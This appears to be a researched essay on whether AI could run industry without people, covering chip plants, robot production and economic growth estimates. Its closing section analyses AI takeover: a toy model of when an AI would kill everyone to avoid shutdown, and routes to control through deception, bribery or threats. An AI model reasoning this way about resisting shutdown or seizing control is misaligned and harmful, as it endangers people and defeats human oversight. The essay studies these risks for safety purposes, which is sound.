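In the slower version of the plan, people land 12 tonnes over about 20 years and end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster version, 41 tonnes grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. These results came from a spreadsheet in which the group entered the closure percentages as targets, so the results aren't evidence that robots could meet those targets. The group also assumed that 3D printers would make half a kilogram of parts an hour, several times the rate of commercial printers at the time. At the commercial rate, each generation might take ten years to build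 the next, though the group expected casting to speed this up.

The plan needs people for most of its duration, to steer the robots and send chips, so it is a better model for an AI that automates industry while people are still around than for one that has just lost them. An AI without people would also start with the world's existing factories, and would mostly lack human labour.

### What "lights-out" means in practice

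A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody needs to be on the production floor, but it still has staff. In 1980, the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced an "unmanned" factory where robots would make robots, and Freitas and Zachary report that it planned to employ 100 people there. An ordinary factory would have needed far more. FANUC has since run production lines unattended for as long as 30 days. After that, people have to bring materials, take away the products and service the machines.

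Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories where robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world". FANUC has such factories, but the claim still appears to be true of factories with no people at all.

Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world. Carriers on overhead tracks move sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and software schedules the work. Bahadur and da Silva describe AI that classifies defects, spots abnormal readings and predicts when a machine will need maintenance. People are "barely present" in the most advanced cleanrooms, according to 3DTested's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, still employs more than 80,000 people.

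Many of the people in a chip plant maintain the machines, which means opening them up, cleaning them, replacing worn parts and calibrating them. SEMI, the industry's trade association, published a white paper on this work in April 2026. The paper's abstract, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, describes current maintenance as "labor-intensive, experience-based". Shim writes in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* that more than 97% of the logistics for spare components isn't designed for robots. So a robot may be able to fit a new part, but a person probably has to unpack it and bring it over.

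SEMI found an average gap of more than eight years between companies recognising that they need common standards for this work and adopting them. It blames incompatible equipment, data and packaging, and argues that technology isn't the obstacle. SEMI writes technical standards, so it has a reason to see the problem that way. But data-centre robots' trouble with fibre cables suggests that technology is at least part of the problem.

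Robots have started to do some of this maintenance. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, has a robot called Dextro servicing its machines at several plants, according to Plant Services' *Meet Dextro, the robot performing maintenance on semiconductor equipment*. Dextro is designed to work alongside technicians. A manager at Boston Dynamics told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, that inspection robots give maintenance teams more "wrench time", which means that people still do the hands-on work.

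The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics expects to deploy more than 100 humanoids over the next few years to handle wafers and do other routine jobs in older plants. Industry Tap's *Humanoid Robots Step Into Chip Factories for the First Time in Europe* (2025) describes the start of this work. 3DTested points out that advanced plants already do these jobs with specialised equipment, so the humanoids will mostly help old plants catch up and won't do much to automate repairs in new ones.

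### From quartz to a finished server

The chip plant is only one stage in making an AI chip. This table follows the silicon from the ground to a data centre. It shows the usual arrangement, though individual sites vary.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry the quartz | Dig, crush and carry the rock | Set explosives, drive or supervise vehicles, repair the crushers |
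| Make silicon | Heat the quartz with carbon in an electric furnace | Tend the furnace, drain off the molten silicon, replace the lining |
| Purify the silicon | Turn it into a vapour and deposit it as very pure rods | Remove the rods, maintain pipes and valves |
| Make wafers | Pull a large crystal from molten silicon, then slice and polish it | Load the silicon, change saw wires, service the machines |
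| Print the circuits | Put each wafer through around 1,000 steps over about three months | Clean, calibrate and repair the machines, investigate bad batches |
| Test and package | Cut up the wafer, test the chips and bond them to memory | Bring materials, change tools, clear faults |
| Build the server | Solder small components onto circuit boards | Fit cooling plates, hoses and cables, fix units that fail tests |
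| Install it | Load and test the software | Move the rack, connect power, coolant and fibre |

Machines do most of the processing at every stage, and people mostly load, connect and repair. Lee expects this to continue because it will usually be cheaper to build a specialised machine that does 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. That person has to be on site, so even a small share of the work could still require people in thousands of places.

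The table also leaves out most of the supply chain. Each stage uses chemicals, gases and machines from other companies. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and engineers spend months installing it. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, the host, Clara Collier, asked who would bother to automate the obscure suppliers, where there is less money to make. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do it. She expects physical work to follow the pattern of intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing all at once.

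### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even an AI with excellent robots might not know how to run a chip plant. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. They would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have but haven't written down, such as the settings the Taiwanese specialists use for their machines.

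AI Impacts makes a similar argument in a post about why killing everyone might be suicidal for an AI. Engineers pass on much of their chipmaking knowledge through apprenticeship, and rival organisations have found it hard to copy. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have good hands and still can't make chips. An AI could only be sure it had the skills by testing them across the whole supply chain.

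Chipmaking has so many steps that a newcomer could get every one almost right and still produce almost no working chips. As a simplified example, suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and any of them can ruin it. If each step leaves 99.9% of chips intact, 37% survive. If each leaves 99% intact, only about one in 23,000 survives.

A smaller version of Lee's case occurred in the 2000s, when the United States tried to restart production of Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads. Few records survived, and most of the people who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that the workers hadn't known was important, so interviewing every worker before they left wouldn't have been enough. The engineers got production working by experimenting, which took years rather than decades, but Fogbank was one material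 and a chip plant uses hundreds.

### Could an AI manage without the experts?

Cotra first replied to Lee that AI companies would already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Lee wondered whether it would be, since saving some salaries wouldn't necessarily make a plant run faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies badly want them, but a shortage of experienced workers holds back construction. Lee agreed that people will push for this.

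There is some evidence for Cotra's view. SEMI found broad support in the industry for automating maintenance, and Dextro is already in use. TSMC's experience in Arizona also shows that the know-how can be transferred. The company delayed its first plant there by a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the plant was reportedly producing as high a share of usable chips as similar plants in Taiwan. But in Arizona people were learning from other people, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can learn the whole job that way.

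If an AI did learn this way, it would avoid much of the Fogbank problem. A plant that keeps running also keeps any impurities that happen to help its process, even if nobody knows about them. Taking over a running plant one task at a time should therefore be much easier than restarting one that has shut down.

Cotra also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Fogbank supports this too, since people recovered that lost know-how by experiment. The main obstacle is time, because a wafer takes about three months to go through a modern plant. An AI that learned only from finished chips would therefore get about four rounds of feedback a year. It could learn faster by testing single steps and trying many settings at once. A very capable AI might also need fewer tries than people do, though nobody has tested how many.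 The plant's equipment, power and chemical supplies would also have to last while the AI practised.

Scavenging chips has the best evidence behind it. AI chips often last for years, and *DumpsterCluster* ran a large language model on discarded ones. Robots need less computing power than that. The computer in a driverless car is probably powerful enough to run one, and the small chips that control motors and batteries are in almost every vehicle and appliance. The world makes about a trillion chips and other semiconductor components a year, so a robot population in the thousands would be unlikely to run out soon. Machines would have to find, remove and test the chips, but that is far easier than making them. An AI that relied on scavenging would still lack full closure, but it would have a larger stock of chips and more time to learn how to make them.

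An AI could also settle for worse chips. Companies design their supply chains to make chips cheaply in huge numbers, but an AI that only needed to keep itself running could use a simpler process, even if it was slow and wasteful. The strongest evidence is that TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip in 2020, without any EUV machines, but the older lithography machines it used are still extremely complicated. The hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip in his parents' garage with mostly second-hand or home-made equipment, but it had only 100 transistors, compared with more than 100 billion in a current AI chip.

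One possible compromise is electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit directly with a beam of electrons. Chipmakers already use it to make masks, the master patterns that ordinary lithography machines copy onto wafers. A modern mask writer takes roughly ten hours per mask. If drawing one layer of a large AI chip took equally long, and the chip had 70 layers, one machine would need about a month per chip. No company would accept that, since an EUV machine can expose more than 100 wafers an hour. But 1,000 electron-beam machines could draw about 12,000 chips a year, enough to replace the failures among 120,000 chips if 10% failed annually. This would simplify only the lithography. The AI would still need pure silicon, all the other processing steps and a way to build 1,000 precision machines.

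## How soon could a machine-run industry exist?

Nobody can reliably say when a machine-run industry could exist, because nobody knows when AI will be able to do every kind of human work. The estimates of two people who have debated that question in detail differ by at least 40 years. If AI could already do all that work, the best available calculations suggest that a largely automated industry would take several years to build and could then double in size every year or two.

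### How fast people could build the robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots factories could make if robots suddenly became good at most manual work. They started from production in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
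| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't put much weight on this projection, because humanoid production started from almost nothing and most buyers in 2025 wanted the robots for research or marketing.

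Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint expects companies to ship more than 50,000 this year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Compared with Epoch AI's figure for 2025, that is a doubling time of a little over seven months. Shops, theme parks and other service businesses drove most of the recent growth, while factories and warehouses were mostly still running trials, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The counts are rough, with estimates for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

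Denain and Rivière used past emergencies to estimate how much a sudden rush of demand could speed up production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shifted industry to weapons, and 2.8-fold a year after that shift. For Soviet tanks, the yearly growth factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on world production of small piloted drones, raising the factor from 1.11 to 1.32. In the cases they thought most comparable to robots, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the top of that range would raise growth to fivefold a year, doubling production every five months.

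New factories take months or years to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

Precision gears are the parts most likely to run short. A robot's motors spin fast but push weakly, so each major joint needs a gearbox called a reducer, which trades speed for force. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought them all. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, since they don't need cleanrooms or nanometre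 precision, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

Their forecast assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Ordinary market forecasts are far lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), from another market research firm, puts shipments at just over 510,000 by 2030.

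Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to operate them. They mostly leave out robots building other robots, which they expect to matter a bit later and to shorten their timelines. Their study therefore estimates how quickly people could supply a machine-run industry with robots. At 10 million a year, it would take three years to make 30 million, which is in the range Lee thinks an AI would need. Fewer might be enough if they worked around the clock, since a year has more than four times as many hours as a person usually works.

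### What happens when robots build the factories too

Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work, including making more robots and factories. The method uses input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore aluminium smelters use. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

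An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Factories make machines, and power stations supply them with electricity. Both industries consist entirely of machines, including the robots that run them.

- 100 machines in the works make 180 new machines a year.
- It takes another 100 machines, in power stations, to supply those works with electricity.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

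This economy has 200 machines and makes 180 a year. Twenty of those replace worn-out machines, which leaves 160 for expansion. So it grows at a rate of 160/200, or 80% a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.8 = 0.87 years, or about ten months. The owners have to divide the new machines evenly between the two industries, because extra factories would stand idle without extra power.

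If the power stations switch from gas to a technology that needs twice as many machines for the same electricity, the economy needs 300 machines to make the same 180. Thirty of the 180 replace worn-out machines, so the growth rate is 150/300, or 50%, and the doubling time rises to about 17 months.

Delays have a similar effect, because at any moment many of the newest machines are waiting to start work. If the economy keeps its original power stations but each new machine takes six months to install, the growth rate falls from 80% to about 57%, and doubling takes a little over 14 months.

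With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment it needs. The growth rate is *g*. A computer finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest possible *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

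### What the calculation gives

Binder used American tables from 2017 covering 402 industries and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The more technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of those industries and adds two, for robots and AI computing. It assumes a robot costs $30,000 to build. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds complications one by one.

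| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

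The last row is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much output people would choose to consume. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder argues that building many more factories now would be pointless because there would be no workers to staff them, and that owners would reinvest far more once they could manufacture workers.

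The energy row also doesn't cover a complete switch away from fossil fuels. In a separate calculation, with plants running around the clock and no building delays, the economy takes about 1.4 years to double on nuclear power and 1.5 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours isn't nearly enough for reliable solar power. Binder agreed, so a solar-powered economy would probably grow more slowly than calculated.

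Binder's article suggests that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would make no significant difference. The technical version doesn't really support that. With plants running around the clock, a tenfold increase in both costs raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. That is still much faster than today's economy, which takes decades to double.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With free labour and less detailed tables, the doubling time averages 1.3 years across 16 other sets of national figures, including a second American one, and Germany is slowest at 1.8 years. Letting production methods adapt to robots changes the result more. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers options like cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older production methods that used more labour, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight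 months.

All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries to reproduce itself, whereas today's economy mostly serves consumers. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from about 5% to almost 20%, so Binder expects the first doubling to take several years. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The robot estimate is similar in scale to Denain and Rivière's higher figures, although they based theirs on gears and factory sites.

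The start is slow partly because the automated sector begins small. If it began at 1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would still need more than six years to match the rest. Binder's estimate is shorter because investors would also divert existing machinery, materials and construction crews into automation.

### Forethought's three stages

The research organisation Forethought had reached similar speeds a year earlier. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, divides the change into three stages:

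1. AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots might double in about a year at first. It would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make.
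3. Very small machines build almost anything, possibly doubling in days or weeks.

The first stage could come much sooner than the second because it needs no new robots. AI would still depend on people as much as before, however much output grew. Lee thinks a society where AI makes the decisions and people follow its instructions through earpieces could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He doubts that people would put up with it, though.

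Forethought estimated the doubling time for the second stage in two ways. First, American manufacturing adds about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if AI makes the factories more productive. Second, a $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the owners would also have to build new factories, which makes one or two years more realistic. After further adjustments, Forethought settles on about a year, though an appendix also suggests "a few years".

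Forethought's and Binder's estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both estimates depend on how much today's equipment can produce in a year.

The evidence for the third stage is much thinner. Forethought points out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physical things with brains can multiply that fast. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI calls this kind of comparison weak evidence on its own and argues that almost nobody has worked out how hard such machines would be to develop.

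### A speed, but not a date

Binder's calculation assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and Binder argues that such an AI could also control robots well enough for physical work. Binder thinks current systems aren't close to this and that it could arrive in 2030 or 2050. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables describe how fast factories could multiply if labour were no obstacle and can't show when that will be true.

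Chips could limit growth even if the assumption holds. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought making advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy, because the industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long waits by building more capacity. But Binder acknowledged that a chip shortage might not show up in the tables because chips are counted within a larger industry, and that growth could suffer badly if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing power as assumed.

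Input-output tables measure goods in dollars, so they have the same drawback as measuring closure by weight: an essential input can count for very little. Lithography machines are a tiny share of the economy's spending, but a fab can't print advanced chips without one. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, although the country buys most of its advanced chips from Taiwan.

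Some jobs might be hard to automate for other reasons, such as the poor sense of touch in robot hands. Binder argues that this would matter less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other jobs could move into that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Binder expects that AI would probably have worked out how to do the remaining tasks by then.

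This is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate jobs would prevent fast growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could survive without people. In Binder's example, the economy is 20 times larger but needs as many workers as before, so it would stop if they all died. The workers would also have to be in the right places, such as Lee's mine in Chile.

However, an AI could become self-sufficient before the economy had doubled, because it would need only a small industry that could make everything it used. Binder's doubling times are therefore a better guide to how fast such an industry could grow than to when it could first sustain itself.

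Companies might also be slow to adopt the technology, but Binder thinks this would delay the explosion by a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive. AI workers might spread faster than past inventions because a firm could take them on much as it hires skilled people. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. This argument is most convincing for office work, because a mine or power company would still have to buy and install the robots.

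Governments could forbid the build-out. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it but thinks a permanent halt would be very hard to achieve. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China could end up with a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, every other country would have to join. This argument against a lasting ban is strongest for rival countries, since industrial output can become military power. It is weaker over a few years, when a small number of companies and governments may control the best AI and the chips it runs on.

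Some readers doubted that there would be enough demand, and one asked who would want to buy a car every other day. Others answered that rival states or companies could keep building without consumer demand, for example in an arms race. Binder replies that countries and firms that consumed most of their output would soon fall behind those that reinvested it. That makes fast growth likely under fierce competition, but people who faced less competition might well choose to grow more slowly.

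### How fast driverless taxis have spread

Driverless taxis offer a rough check on these arguments because they are robots that already do a common human job. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and aimed for freeways from the start, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Its sister company Waymo first offered the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, 16 years later.

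Waymo has since had to stop those rides twice. The first pause followed incidents in construction zones in May 2026 and lasted until late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides across the country, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

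Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles, which show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. So a robot can do better than people on average and still lose permission to work because it handles a few unusual situations badly.

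The November pause doesn't fit Binder's picture of regulation very well. After one state's ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin instead of carrying on where it could. But this may be a short pause by a company protecting its reputation, and it doesn't show what rival countries would do with much more at stake.

Waymo has grown more slowly than Binder expects an automated economy to grow. In September 2026 it gave 50% more rides in California than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, rides double about every 20 months. The company plans to grow faster, from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That would double the fleet about every six months, as fast as humanoid robot production grew in recent years.

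The cars also still need people. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped about four times per 100 rides between July and September. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the total amount of help grew with the miles driven. A machine-run industry couldn't rely on help from people, although a more capable AI might be able to provide it instead.

Robotaxis are in some ways a harder case than industrial robots, because they share the road with strangers, while a company can control who enters its factory. Power lines and mine roads, though, are more like public streets. In another way robotaxis were an easier case, because carmakers already knew how to build reliable cars by the million, and nobody yet knows how to do that with humanoids. Waymo's record suggests that the years spent making a robot reliable can matter more than how fast factories can produce it.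 A much more capable AI might shorten those years, but we can't tell from Waymo's record by how much.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks it could plausibly happen in 20 years at the earliest, and puts the chance of it happening by then at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

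Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. She also thinks very capable AI might not need ordinary robots if it can direct laboratory research and develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. She and Lee disagree about how quickly AI could invent such machines.

Lee relies more on experience with robots. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small Starship delivery robots were carrying lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and low profits held them back. Once someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap,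 reliable ones.

If the build-out takes about four years, as Binder's results suggest it could, Cotra's forecast of a machine-run industry by 2036 requires AI that can do nearly all physical work by around 2032. That capability could come a little later if companies had already automated much of the supply chain by then, or if a small industry was enough. Lee could accept Binder's growth rates and still keep his 50-year forecast, because most of those years would pass before robots were good enough for Binder's calculation to apply.

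Cotra and Lee both described what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines of any kind weren't taking over more of chip and power production. Lee would expect it sooner if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were still poor.

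Cotra and Lee would interpret specialised machines differently. Cotra would count them as progress because they reduce the number of people AI needs. Lee expects them to leave a small part of many jobs to people, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that he was right.

So far, the evidence from 2026 counts slightly against Lee and doesn't count against Cotra. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, and shipments are on course to roughly triple this year. But he cared just as much about repairs, and manufacturers still publish very little about those. Robots have become better at unfamiliar tasks, so the stagnation that would change Cotra's mind hasn't happened. She also wants a count of the people AI depends on, which nobody has published yet.

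## Would an AI have to be self-sufficient before it was dangerous?

An AI could be dangerous before it was self-sufficient. An AI that still needs human labour has a reason not to kill everyone, provided it cares about surviving and understands what it depends on. But that need does little to stop it from taking control, because it could rule while people went on working, and even less to stop a person from using AI to kill others.

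### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone fell over dead tomorrow, the AI would lose too, since nobody would be left to run the grid or make its chips. This is the dependence argument, and it goes roughly like this:

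1. An AI with long-term aims has to keep running to achieve them.
2. To keep running, it needs equipment that people maintain and replace.
3. It can't be confident of doing that work itself until it has tried all of it in practice.
4. People would notice it trying.
5. So an AI with long-term aims wouldn't kill everyone without first doing something that people could see.

Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, accept that an AI needs equipment. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the book's website, they say that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure. But they conclude that because an AI would find matter and energy useful whatever it wanted, its need for infrastructure is also a reason to take control of it.

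It is also hard to dispute that AI in 2026 needs people. The disagreements are about how confident an AI would have to be before it acted, whether people would recognise the warning, and whether the AI would need to kill anyone to achieve its goals.

### How confident is confident enough?

AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone while relying on untested skills would be risking its future. But leaving people alive is also risky, since they might shut it down or build a rival. The AI wouldn't need to make chips right away, because existing chips last for years, and it could save the remaining fuel by cutting power to every building it didn't use. It would only need a good enough chance of learning the remaining skills before its equipment failed.

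How good a chance it needs depends on how serious a threat shutdown is. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) describes Saklakov's model, in which people may shut down an AI they control in each period, and the AI can remove that risk by accepting a one-off loss to confront them. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens when the AI also needs human labour.

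Let *p* be the chance that people shut the AI down in any year. Each year of operation is worth 1 to the AI, but it values every year 5% less than the one before. It compares three outcomes:

- It cooperates and accepts the risk of shutdown. This is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *p*)).
- It kills everyone and manages to rebuild industry, so it runs forever. This is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.
- It kills everyone, fails to rebuild, and stops after three years. This is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85.

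If *q* is its chance of rebuilding, killing everyone is the better bet when

20*q* + 2.85(1 − *q*) > 1 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *p*))

| Yearly chance of shutdown | Value of cooperating | Chance of rebuilding it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | 81% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 43% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 24% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 8% |

An AI that expects people to leave it alone would have to be fairly sure it could rebuild before attacking. One that expects them to shut it down within a few years might attack even with a low chance of rebuilding. Longer-lasting equipment also reduces how sure the AI would need to be. If it could run for ten years instead of three on salvaged chips and solar panels, the 43% in the second row would fall to 19%. The calculation leaves out the chance that the attack itself fails, and including it would raise all these figures.

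The threat of shutdown can make an attack more likely. Potapov describes a loop in which people who suspect an AI are quicker to shut it down, which gives the AI more reason to act first. Potapov thinks industry in space could offer a way out. An AI building factories there would at first depend on Earth for precision parts, so it would lose a great deal in an early war. As it came to depend on Earth less, people would lose the power to shut it down without a war. Potapov doesn't put numbers on any of this and accepts that AI would still need good aims. An AI that behaved well only because it depended on Earth would have no reason to continue once it could manage alone.

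### Would people recognise the warning?

AI Impacts points out that it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its aims. That is surely true of a secret chip plant. But companies want AI to run chip plants and are paying to make that possible, so an AI could practise most of the skills it needed openly and at its owners' expense. People would see each success as good business rather than a warning.

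*One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives another reason for hope. An AI that wanted to replace people would need a long time to build its own industry, and other AIs would appear in that time, including some that would defend people. The post assumes, without giving evidence, that an AI determined to save humanity is as likely to appear as one determined to kill it.

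One commenter replied that an unfriendly AI would cooperate too, while checking at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. The commenter thought that setting ten unfriendly AIs against each other wouldn't help, and that people need an AI that doesn't want to betray them. Another commenter agreed that the AI's dependence gives people more time, but said that they could simply go without power for a while before they died.

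Cotra still thinks it's worth watching for steps towards self-sufficiency, since an AI that tried to take over within months would have to take them. But she doesn't think people should wait until an AI is clearly self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place, partly because an AI might become self-sufficient in secret by manipulating or coercing people.

### Taking control without killing anyone

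AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the workers it needs until it has learned their skills. This might be possible, but the AI would need all of them to cooperate, and they live all over the world. Persuading them would be much harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group.

That would be a good answer if each worker had to agree to serve an AI, but most wouldn't have to. Miners and electricians already work for companies whose owners they never meet. An AI that controlled those companies could keep paying their wages, and it would only have to deceive, bribe or threaten the much smaller number of people who could stop it.

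In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky similarly argued that AIs without bodies could win human allies through money, deception, threats or promises of better treatment later. He imagined several hundred million copies of an AI with ordinary human abilities rather than a superintelligence, and expected people to create most of them because they are profitable. He assumed the AIs were working together against people, so the essay addresses whether they could win, not whether they would try.

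AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario, shows how the order of events could work:

- By the end of 2027, an AI has gained decisive influence over its developer and the US government, mostly through ordinary lobbying and office politics. It holds off from an open coup because people could probably still pull the plug.
- In 2028 it directs the construction of robot factories. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high pay, and it instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month.
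- By late 2029 the robots have made nearly all human work unnecessary.
- In mid-2030 the AI's successor kills almost everyone, because people are in the way of its expansion.

For about two and a half years in this story, people have lost control but are alive, and many are richer than before. The scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way, and its robot factories may well grow faster than is realistic. Slower growth would mean the AI needed human workers for longer, but it wouldn't give people back control.

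The earlier calculation suggests why an AI might prefer this plan. If it could remove the risk of shutdown and keep people working, it would get the full 20, minus whatever it lost in taking control, and wouldn't have to rely on being able to rebuild anything. Killing its workers early would be a mistake even if it cared nothing for them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of AI Impacts' post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI) expected the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

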